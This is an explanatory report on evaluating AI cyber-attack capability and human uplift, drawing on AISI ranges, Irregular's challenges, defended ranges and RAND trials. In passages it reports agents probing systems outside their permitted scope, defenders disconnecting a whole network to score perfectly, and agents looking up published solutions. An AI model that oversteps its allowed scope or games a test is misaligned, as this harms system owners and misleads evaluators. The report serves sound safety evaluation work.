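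Balassone and colleagues attribute the split to the layout of the networks. The company's machines could mostly reach one another, while barriers between parts of the military network kept attackers at the edge. But the company's security tools had passwords that the attackers could find and use, and they say changing those passwords was the most effective thing any defender did. With only two networks, it is hard to separate the effect of the layout from that of the passwords.

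Wins and losses alone would be a poor measure of uplift on either network. The attackers always won on one and never won on the other, so a slightly better or worse attacker would probably have got the same result. The number of machines they took over is more informative. On the company network, it averaged 4.6 when Opus 4.6 was defending and 9.8 when alias2-mini was. To compare people with and without AI, evaluators would need a network that only some of those people can beat.

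The agents imitated their assigned groups only loosely. Between 55% and 80% of the techniques they used on the company network appeared in their assigned group's ATT&CK profile. Balassone and colleagues argue that investigators could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups. But they also write that the agents' traces "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles", because the agents used at most about a third of each group's documented techniques that were possible on these networks.

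The 55–80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well an agent with no assigned group would match the same profiles. Many groups scan networks and guess passwords, and all 20 runs opened with both. The agents also left out much of what makes some of these groups hard to catch, such as using custom malware and covering their tracks. All the attackers used the same model and supporting software, which may explain some of their similarity. The lead researchers work at Alias Robotics, which developed both that software and alias2-mini.

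In eight of the ten company runs, the AI attackers took control of Velociraptor, a tool the defenders used to manage their machines, and sent commands through it. None of the five profiles included this. The agents found the tool, worked out that it was useful and changed their plans. A script based on ATT&CK's descriptions of the same groups would have left this out, even though it was one of the most consistent things the attackers did.

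The study has no comparison without AI, so it measures what the agents can do but not how much AI adds. In three of the company runs, the defender never detected the agent, which could mean that the agent was stealthy or that the defender wasn't watching properly. Ordinary scripted attacks on the same networks would show whether the defender could detect a noisy attack, and how much of the damage an attacker could do with the exposed passwords and no AI.

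## What do cyber ranges show about AI attackers?

On a cyber range, an AI agent attacks without a script, so it has to plan, adapt and recover on its own. The range's builders still make many choices in advance that affect what a success or failure means. The UK's AISI built its early ranges around a planted path to the goal, but its newest range, Zero Energy, has no such path. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, gives them real products to attack. Another group of researchers lets an AI defender alter the network during the attack.

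### How a range test runs

The evaluators first decide how much access the attacker starts with. In AISI's early ranges, the agent started inside the network (Ghanem, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, 2025). It didn't have to trick an employee or break in from the internet, so the results apply only to attackers who can get into the network some other way.

The agent then receives a goal, such as taking over the whole network, and a machine with ordinary hacking tools. Supporting software, called a scaffold, passes the model's commands to that machine and returns the output. After that, the evaluators rarely intervene. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) reports that the operator sometimes had to send "continue" when an agent paused for instructions, but never gave tactical advice.

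An agent could keep trying for weeks, so evaluators usually set a limit in hours or in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached its limit of 100 million tokens. A failed attempt therefore means only that the model didn't succeed within the limit.

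The same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators repeat the attack, often about ten times. Even then, three successes in ten are compatible with true success rates from about 7% to 65%.

To score an attempt, evaluators may check whether the agent reached the goal, or count the steps it completed, the flags it found or the machines it took over. Ghanem adds that AISI also goes through the logs, partly with automatic graders, to see where agents get stuck. Where an agent got stuck can change what a result means. For example, the first version of Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", AISI's range for industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary computers. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model couldn't attack industrial equipment.

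### Why AISI moved on from puzzles

Before it built ranges, AISI used capture-the-flag challenges, which are easy to grade but, according to Ghanem, differ from real networks in several ways. Most ran only on Linux and contained just a handful of machines, all visible to one another. Players also post solutions to public challenges online, so a model may have learned them.

Puzzle designers also leave out most of the false leads and slow exploration that an intruder faces on a company's network, because players would find them boring. Ghanem thought this work was probably one of the bottlenecks where comparing people with models would be most valuable. If he is right, puzzles omit some of the work in which uplift might be largest.

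AISI was also running out of puzzles that models couldn't solve. No model could complete its expert-level challenges before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. AISI estimates time horizons with another set of self-contained tasks, six of which would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

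### Ranges with a planted path

AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", its 32-step attack on a corporate network. The first version of Mythos Preview solved it in three of ten attempts, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved it in six of ten attempts and solved another range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. AISI pointed out that a model can improve noticeably without a new release, so a test result applies only to the version tested.

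A planted path guarantees that the range has a solution, so a model that fails has either missed something or run out of budget. The designers also know the steps along the path, so they can measure partial progress. Ghanem argued that people should design the path as a whole, because software that assembles a range from standard parts tends to lose the connections between them. One such connection might be a document on one machine that reveals how another part of the network works.

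The guarantee also makes the range easier than many real targets, which may have no route that an attacker could find in a reasonable time. An agent on such a range never has to decide whether a target is worth the effort.

The early ranges also had no active defenders or defensive software, and AISI did not penalise a model for actions that would set off an alert. A noisy agent could therefore score as well as a stealthy one. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

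AISI had known about this weakness since at least early 2025, when Ghanem said that avoiding detection was probably the first ability he would want to check and described plans for ranges with realistic monitoring. More than a year later, the ranges still had none. This may be partly because people who know how to build such networks are busy defending real ones, which is a reason Ghanem gave for the shortage of good ranges generally.

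### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The simulated company's accounts and computers are separated into three groups, for corporate work, management and research. Zorz lists protections that include encrypted or signed internal traffic, endpoint protection and a dedicated workstation for administrators.

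AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details for the company's systems. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the research group's Windows systems, which they had to prove by recovering a stored form of the administrator's password. AISI told them only the goal.

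| Model | Range solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra has 11 completed runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Counting that run as a failure would hardly change the result.

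A model with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in all 12 runs about 7% of the time, so a perfect score doesn't prove that the model always succeeds. But the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be explained by chance. AISI also says that the Astra models devised new techniques, which it had not seen any model do on its earlier ranges.

The measured success rate depended heavily on the token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every run, but its median run used 73.1 million tokens. With a limit of 50 million, at least half of those runs would have failed, and AISI could have reported a success rate of 50% or less instead of 100%.

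### The caveats

Zorz writes that much of AISI's technical report covers the limits of the test. Most of these limits suggest that a well-run company would be harder to attack than Zero Energy, but a few suggest it would be easier.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released versions. The results are still relevant to misuse, because an attacker might get around the safeguards or wait for a model without them. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in its internal evaluations. It has since measured a smaller gap, but AISI does not assume that open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

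Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, but no person or AI system investigated its alerts or responded to the attack. This could be the most important caveat, because the runs took so long. The fastest successful run took more than five hours, whereas when the US agency CISA tested a water utility, security staff isolated the affected computers within 20 minutes. In the same exercise, nobody at the government organisation acted on the alerts, so an attack as slow as those on Zero Energy might have succeeded there.

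Zero Energy had no planted path, but a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so they could skip an early stage of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same shortcut and still failed, so the error didn't make the range easy. AISI would have to fix the router and repeat the runs to find out how much the error helped the two models that succeeded.

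AISI turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that protects login secrets, because they didn't work well inside the simulation. Turning off that feature may matter, since the goal was to recover a login secret. The systems also had no security updates from September 2026 or later. This makes the range easier but not necessarily less realistic, because many real organisations are at least that far behind.

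The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, which AISI calls unusual today because most organisations rely on cloud services. Without cloud services, the attacker had fewer systems to understand but also fewer places to look for mistakes. Zero Energy also had no real users or forgotten old machines, which often give attackers a way into real companies. The range could therefore have been harder to attack than the average business, even if it was easier than a very well defended one.

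The goal was also narrow, because a model that recovered the administrator's password didn't then have to find valuable data, remove it unnoticed or keep its access for weeks. However, AISI expects that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results.

AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so their perfect scores on Zero Energy measure autonomous capability rather than uplift.

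### Real products as targets

Even a range without a planted path is a network built for testing. FrontierCyber, Irregular's set of 226 challenges, uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model gets an objective that the testers can verify, but no planted flaw or predefined route. It may have to discover a zero-day, a flaw that nobody has reported. These challenges concern the security of particular products, whereas most range tests involve moving through a network.

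GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular had sorted the challenges by expected difficulty beforehand.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predictions don't fit the results very well. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three groups, and GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. Predicting difficulty must be much harder when nobody knows the solution, or even whether there is one. For the same reason, it isn't clear what the zeros in the last row mean. The models may have missed flaws a human expert would have found, or some products may have had no exploitable flaw.

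The successes are easier to interpret, because the flaws existed outside the test. GPT-6 Astra found new flaws in a widely used database system, the engine that runs web pages' code in a common browser, and a modern mobile device. Irregular is reporting them to the companies or developers responsible. But Irregular had disabled one of the browser's main protections, so the browser flaw alone would not let an attacker take over the browser under normal settings.

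Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, but the same model solved Zero Energy, which AISI also calls hardened, in every completed run. The findings are compatible because AISI uses "hardened" to describe a company network, while Irregular uses it to describe individual products. A network can have sensible protections throughout and still contain a combination of weaknesses that its designers missed.

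The difference matters under OpenAI's safety policy, which rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out complete new attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal. Zero Energy closely resembles the second condition, and Constantin reports that AISI thinks its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. FrontierCyber is closer to the first condition, for which the evidence is weaker. Neither condition requires comparing the model's abilities with what an attacker could have done without it.

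Irregular also ran a set of 22 narrower challenges. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models were almost level at avoiding detection, at 52% and 51%. There were few challenges of each kind, so these results are only suggestive. Avoiding detection matters little on a range where nobody is watching, so better results on such a range could exaggerate how much more dangerous a model has become to a company with an alert security team.

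### Adding an active defender

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues provide the best evidence of what a defender changes. They ran the same attacker on the same networks with and without AI defenders. Like AISI's early ranges, the networks contained weaknesses for the attacker to find, but the defenders could remove them during the test. The attacker and the main defender both used Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers repeated the tests with a smaller defending model, alias2-mini, and got nearly identical results on the two networks below.

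Each attack lasted an hour, and the table shows how many flags the attacker captured.

| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender, protecting one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

(The paper's introduction says that the attacker captured 100% of the flags on both undefended networks, but its detailed results give 20 of 30 for the larger one.)

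Protecting one machine did little because other machines had the same weakness. When a defender secured one web server on the small network, the attacker used the other. On the large network, one defender protected a database that the attacker never reached, and the attacker captured 20 flags, as many as with no defence. The researchers still credit that defender with 33% success because they count the ten flags the attacker missed as defended, although it had missed the same ten with no defence.

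For between $1.31 and $6.41, a defender with control of every machine stopped the attacker completely, partly because it could act fast. On the small network, it secured all six machines within minutes, while the attacker took 29 minutes to capture its first flag even without opposition.

On the 30-machine network, however, the successful defenders blocked so many connections that no one could reach any server, including customers and staff. The published comparison covers flags, time and cost, but not whether the company could still use its network. An AI defender can get a perfect score by disconnecting everything unless the test also checks whether harmless activity gets through, as MITRE's now does.

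The researchers also used two more realistic networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for military and government clients. On the military network, the attacker took over all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when Opus 4.6 was defending. On the company network, Opus 4.6 reduced the number of captured machines by 45% and slowed the attacker's progress by a factor of three. Alias2-mini noticed the attacker on that network ten times sooner than Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to change exposed passwords and locked itself out of systems. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

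The defenders had a 30-minute head start on these two networks, and they had administrative passwords and access to monitoring tools on all of the networks. The researchers argue that these advantages are realistic because companies know their own networks and intruders don't. That is fair, and real companies have months to prepare instead of half an hour, but they rarely know that an attack is about to begin. Some of the researchers work for the companies that developed alias2-mini and supplied the more realistic networks, so they have a commercial interest in defended ranges.

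### How long the tests stayed difficult

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to full marks that it can no longer distinguish between them. Mythos Preview's later checkpoint did not fully saturate The Last Ones, but AISI had already warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy. The Astra models saturated Zero Energy the first time AISI tested them on it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

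On the Zero Energy range, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and the two newer models always succeeded, so the success rate doesn't show how far the newer models are above the level required. AISI could make the range more informative by reducing the token budget, as it does for its shorter tasks. But it would then be measuring efficiency, and a well-funded attacker can make up for inefficiency by spending more on tokens.

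FrontierCyber has lasted better. GPT-6 Astra failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges, and Irregular can add new products as companies release them. But a challenge changes when a company fixes a flaw that a model has found, so Irregular compared both models on the same snapshot of the benchmark. Scores from different snapshots may not be comparable.

Published solutions can also make a test less useful. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested AI agents on a commercial training range with 27 flags, and in one run a team of Opus 4.6 agents appeared to capture 19. The agents had looked up solutions online, and the researchers could confirm only 14 of the flags as legitimate. A private range avoids this problem, but outsiders can't check it as easily.

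Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues propose defended ranges as a lasting answer to saturation. They argue that if the attacker and defender both use the latest models, the defence will improve as the attack does and the test will stay difficult. This might keep scores away from 100%, but it would also make them hard to compare over time. If attackers succeeded half the time in both 2026 and 2027, both sides might have improved a lot or neither might have improved at all. Evaluators would need to keep an old defender as a fixed reference, and it would have to be one that at least some attackers can beat.

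### From an agent's success to a person's uplift

A novice with no chance of solving Zero Energy might raise their success rate by close to 100 percentage points by handing the task to GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. If a team of experts could solve the same range 90% of the time in six weeks, the model could add at most 10 points to their success rate, but it might cut the time to a day. A study that recorded only success would miss most of that benefit.

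AISI's estimate that a capable person would need 20 hours for The Last Ones is useful for judging such savings, but it doesn't show how often people succeed. The planted path makes that range suitable for measuring success with and without AI, because evaluators know it has a solution and can score partial progress. Without a planted path, human participants could spend weeks on a target that none of them can break into, and evaluators would learn little about AI from their failures.

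Testing a model on real products allows a rough comparison with people, which testing on simulated networks does not. Security researchers and criminals have strong reasons to look for flaws in widely used software, so if a model finds one in the latest version of a popular database, this suggests it has done something people had not managed or bothered to do. The evidence is weak, because someone may have found the flaw earlier and kept it secret. It also doesn't show how well those people would have done with the model's help.

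Comparisons between AI agents and people don't measure uplift either. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite ARTEMIS, a system of AI agents that outperformed nine of ten human participants when testing a university network of 8,000 machines. The test compared AI alone with people alone, so it doesn't show how much the participants would have gained from using ARTEMIS.

Measured uplift can depend heavily on whether the range is defended. Suppose a trial on the six-machine network compares novices working without AI, who capture no flags, with novices who leave the whole attack to an AI agent. With no defender, AI raises the novices' score from 0 to 6. With a defender in control of every machine, both groups score 0 and the measured uplift disappears, although the model and the novices are the same. An uplift figure from an undefended range is therefore a poor guide to attacks on organisations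 that respond quickly, and a figure from a heavily defended range could hide a serious danger to organisations that don't.

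## How much does AI help human attackers in controlled trials?

The most direct evidence on cyber uplift comes from RAND's randomised trial, which AISI commissioned to measure how much AI helps people who are not expert attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of hacking tasks leading to a final goal. The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half the participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the models as chatbots, asking for advice and carrying out the attacks themselves.

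Aguirre and colleagues reported results separately for novices and for technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The gains of 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants were on the easiest chain, and most estimates of the effect on finishing a chain were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so completion rates on those chains are a very poor measure of uplift. A participant who got two thirds of the way through with AI, but only a tenth without it, would have counted as not finishing in both cases.

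AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. A criminal who lacks basic skills would benefit from the same teaching, but one who expects a payout may not need the encouragement. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological risks, warns that participants' incentives can dramatically affect how well they do.

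Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. Comparing only the people who finished can also bias the result, despite random assignment, because AI can change who finishes. Suppose only the two quickest novices finish without AI, in 3 hours each. With AI, those two finish in 1.5 hours each, and three slower novices also finish, in 6 hours each. AI has helped all five, but the average time has risen from 3 hours to 4.2.

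The chatbots' safeguards also hindered participants. Half the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. RAND therefore measured the uplift from models that sometimes refused to help, and the same people might have done better with a model without safeguards.

### Why "not significant" is not "no effect"

A result is not statistically significant if chance alone could plausibly have produced it. This doesn't make the true effect zero, or even small.

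Take an invented trial with 40 people in each arm. That is roughly the size of RAND's comparisons if its 157 participants were split evenly by skill and everyone attempted the chain. In the invented trial, 20% succeed without AI and 38% succeed with it, a difference of 18 points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary by chance if the trial were repeated, is

√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 40 + 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.099, or 9.9 points.

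The 95% confidence interval (the estimate ± 1.96 standard errors) runs from about −1 to +37 points. It includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, but it also includes 30 points, which would be a very large effect. The result therefore doesn't show that the model was harmless or that AI nearly doubled novices' success.

The trial was also too small to begin with. Power is the chance that a trial will produce a significant result if the effect is real. If AI really does raise success from 20% to 38%, a trial with 40 people per arm has a power of only about 44%, so it would miss the effect more often than not. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires

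(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.38 × 0.62) ÷ 0.18² ≈ 96 people per arm.

Detecting smaller effects or meeting a stricter standard of evidence requires a far larger trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new causal claims.

| True change in success rate | Significance threshold | People per arm for 80% power |
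|---|---|---|
| 20% to 38% | 0.05 | 96 |
| 20% to 38% | 0.005 | 163 |
| 20% to 25% | 0.05 | about 1,090 |

A trial of RAND's size had little chance of confirming a five-point gain among technical participants, and was poorly suited to showing that novices gain more than technical people. If the invented trial also had 80 technical participants, whose success rose from 50% without AI to 55% with it, the novices' gain would be 13 points larger. But the interval for that gap would run from about −16 to +42 points. Aguirre and colleagues rightly describe their evidence of higher uplift among novices as limited.

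*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot of a laboratory protocol with volunteers, concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". It argues that regulators are not currently making a single go/no-go decision, so studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour. Description is the best use of a small pilot. But AI developers have capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and a description of ten people's behaviour can't show whether an average difference between groups was due to chance. Reporting the estimate with its interval avoids a yes-or-no verdict and still shows the uncertainty.

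Besides chance, AI use in the comparison group can hide an effect. The measured uplift would shrink if participants in that group secretly used chatbots or read the AI-written answers that *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out are now included in search engines.

### The same challenges, with an agent

In RAND's April 2026 follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code with the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent, which can run commands itself, solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People occasionally stepped in when a process hung.

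At least three things had changed since the trial.

| | Trial, 2025–26 | Follow-up, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and others | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Form of AI | Chatbot that gives advice | Agent that runs commands |
| Person's role | Carries out the attack | Writes simple prompts, restarts stuck processes |
| Comparison group | People without AI | None |

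RAND's results can't show which change mattered most. Running one of the 2025 models in Claude Code would show how much the agent tools contributed, and giving novices the newer models as chatbots would show how much came from the models. The person's role may have mattered a great deal, because a novice with a chatbot has to understand the advice, type the commands correctly and describe what went wrong, while an agent does all of this itself.

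In the follow-up, RAND did not randomly assign novices to work with or without the agent, so it does not provide a second randomised estimate of uplift. The researchers already knew that the challenges had solutions and presumably had no trouble installing the software. Some novices might fail to install it, or give up when a process hangs. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that setting up Claude Code may still daunt non-technical users, although a chatbot can talk them through it.

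One model also exploited progress that a different model had made earlier on the same system, which saved it time and money. This ability is worrying in a real attack, because a company that only partly cleans up after one break-in may make the next one easier. In the test, the earlier progress gave the second model a head start that RAND's human participants did not have.

Even so, the follow-up is strong evidence that the trial's estimates were out of date within months. If most novices could get the agent running, their uplift on the harder challenges would be close to 100 points. Any plausible sampling error in the original trial would be small by comparison.

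### Experienced testers with an agent

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, ran a randomised study of people working with an agent. They matched 40 people in 20 pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could not use any language model. Each person had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a simulated network.

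Participants had to decide what to attack and then report each weakness with evidence, rather than capture a flag. Experts scored every valid finding from 1 to 8 points by severity.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| People with findings inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who tested systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

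In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both the higher score and more findings, which is very unlikely to be chance. The difference in access to the internal network was 50 percentage points. A 95% interval that ignores the pairing runs from roughly 24 to 76 points, so the effect is clear, but its size is uncertain. Someone working without AI had the highest individual score, 158.

Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once without a human. It made 22 valid findings and scored 76, more than the average participant with AI, but never reached the internal network. It kept working on one web application, while a participant who hit the same obstacle told the agent to try another application and got through. Another participant's agent reported that it had run out of options. The participant told it to keep looking, and it then broke into the internal network. A third participant accepted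 a similar report from the agent and stopped.

These cases suggest that people improved the agent's performance, as Yu and colleagues conclude. But one failed run is weak evidence that the agent couldn't have succeeded alone. If its chance of getting in were 65%, the same as for people using it, a single run would still fail about a third of the time.

The trial had 40 participants but only one network, so the size of the uplift may also depend heavily on one piece of software. Of the 13 people with AI who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same web application. Two of the three who got in without AI used a network gateway instead, which no one with AI exploited. If the network's designers had left out that web application, the measured uplift might have been much smaller, unless the agents had found another way in.

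AI also increased the number of mistakes in the reports. Experts rejected 25.5% of the findings submitted by people with AI, compared with about 19% of those from people without it. One report described a suspected password flaw as an account takeover, though nobody had taken over an account. Counting participants' claims without checking them would therefore have exaggerated the uplift.

Participants with AI made 505 attempts to test systems outside the permitted scope, compared with 8 by those without it. Four people accounted for 87% of the 505. A criminal has no permitted scope, so these attempts wouldn't count as failures in a real attack. But an agent that probes systems across a network without being told to could give defenders more chances to notice it.

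### Do novices or experts gain more?

As part of its safety testing of Llama 3 in 2024, Meta asked 62 employees, half of them experts in offensive security, to attempt one challenge with only the internet and then another with the model as well. Neither the experts nor the non-experts showed significant uplift. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the second result.

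Basque, Doria and colleagues avoided this problem in *Decompiling the Synergy*, a study of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. They gave 24 novices and 24 experts two challenges each and randomly chose which one came with AI. Participants wrote explanations of how to obtain a hidden flag, and graders scored each one out of 8.

With AI, the novices' "understanding rate" (score divided by minutes taken) rose by about 98% and was no longer significantly different from the experts'. The experts' rate did not change significantly. False answers from the AI misled some experts, particularly when they were looking for security flaws.

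This fits the idea that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts, but a person can have a higher understanding rate without solving the challenge. Scoring 2 points in 20 minutes gives a higher rate than solving the challenge for the full 8 points in 100 minutes. A statistically significant gain for novices and an insignificant one for experts also don't prove that the gains differ, as the invented trial showed. Basque and colleagues recruited mainly through personal and professional contacts, and the AI models were from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o. Participants could only read the program's code, not run it, which ruled out much of what a modern agent would do.

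Hack The Box's contest seems to point the other way. IT Brief New Zealand, a trade news site, reports that weaker teams using AI agents were 12.5% slower than similar human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops, while elite teams completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks. Measured by solve rate, though, the best teams benefited less than average. Teams with AI had 3.2 times the solve rate of human-only teams overall, and 1.7 times the rate among the top 5% (27% against 16%).

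Teams apparently decided for themselves whether to use AI, which could bias the overall comparison. The report's references to the leaderboard also suggest that Hack The Box grouped teams by skill according to their results in the contest itself, which would bias the comparison by skill. If an agent lifts a weak team from the bottom of the table to the middle, that team is no longer counted among the weak teams with AI. The AI teams left at the bottom are those whose agents didn't help them enough to move up, so AI would appear to hinder weak teams even if it helped most of them.

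Competition rules can add to this bias. In the student competition described in *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026), teams using autonomous agents, or a mixture of agents and human guidance, completed more of the challenges that required repeated testing. But teams chose how much to automate, and the organisers offered bonus credit of up to 25% for autonomous or customised systems, which gave strong teams an extra reason to build an agent. The organisers required logs of each solution because they couldn't tell from a captured flag alone whether the model or the person did the work.

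In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed a single student, also one of the researchers, who used an AI agent on challenges from an Austrian contest. They compared her with 29 people who had tried the same challenges, but rightly decided against significance tests. Her account helps explain how an agent helps a beginner get started, but it can't show how much a typical beginner would gain.

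Together, RAND's trial and the reverse-engineering study make it plausible that chatbots helped novices more than experienced people. There is much less evidence about agents. Yu and colleagues found large gains among people matched on experience, so AI evidently helps more than just beginners.

### When task scores and completion disagree

Two biology studies from 2026 show why a large gain on separate tasks may not carry over to a complete project. Zhang and colleagues gave novices written and computer-based problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the problem sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

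*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a laboratory trial in which only 9 of the 153 participants completed the core sequence of tasks. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have more than doubled the completion rate or cut it by about three quarters.

The same participants' partial progress showed more benefit from AI. The researchers broke the laboratory work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. In the cell-culture task, the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. AI apparently helped people get further but didn't help more of them finish, much as it helped RAND's novices most at the beginning of each chain.

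The studies differed in their participants and tasks as well as in whether the work was physical, so they don't isolate the reason for the disagreement. Hacking is also closer to the computer-based problems, since an agent can carry out an attack but can't do physical laboratory work. Still, relying on one kind of measure can mislead. In the laboratory, AI appeared to give no benefit when measured by completion, but the step-by-step results suggested that it gave novices modest help.

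### What it takes to observe skilled attackers

Novices are relatively easy to recruit, but the GAMBiT project, funded by a US intelligence research agency, shows how much harder it is to study skilled attackers. Its researchers studied whether defenders could exploit intruders' psychological biases, such as a tendency to persist with a failing plan. They did not compare people with and without AI, so their experiments are useful here for their lessons about method.

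*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments, run between July 2024 and March 2025, in which skilled participants each spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated business network. For the last two experiments, 238 people expressed interest, 103 took a skills test and 73 passed. The researchers scheduled 64 of them, and 42 finished. At that rate, a two-arm uplift trial with 96 skilled attackers per arm would need about 1,090 people to express interest. If each participant also worked for 16 hours, the trial would involve more than 3,000 hours of hacking.

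Collecting the data was a large job too. Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, recorded participants' keystrokes, commands and network traffic, and asked them every hour what they were trying to do and why. The three sets of data come to about 5.6 terabytes. (This paper counts 20 participants in the last experiment, while the other counts 22.)

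The experiments recorded in detail how people attack a network, including how often they go the wrong way. In two of them, the researchers planted misleading clues, such as a note containing login details that looked like a shortcut. Participants aimed about 68% of their commands at machines on the real route to the goal in the experiment without these clues, compared with about 50% in the later experiment with them. Final results alone would not have shown this wasted effort, which AI might reduce or increase.

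The clues also appeared to reduce how far people got into the network, but the evidence for this is weaker. The p-value was 0.0495, just below the usual 0.05 threshold and well above 0.005. The experiments with and without clues took place in different months, and the researchers don't report randomly assigning people to them.

The researchers ranked progress through the network from 1 to 12, and even among these screened participants, most never got past rank 2 in 16 hours. In a trial of AI assistance on the same network, completion rates without AI would probably be close to zero, as they were on RAND's harder chains. Researchers could still use the hourly reports and command records to see whether AI got people any further.

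## How should a test of AI uplift be designed?

Before recruiting anyone, evaluators should write down who the attacker is, what they are attacking and what they can spend, because every estimate of uplift depends on these choices.

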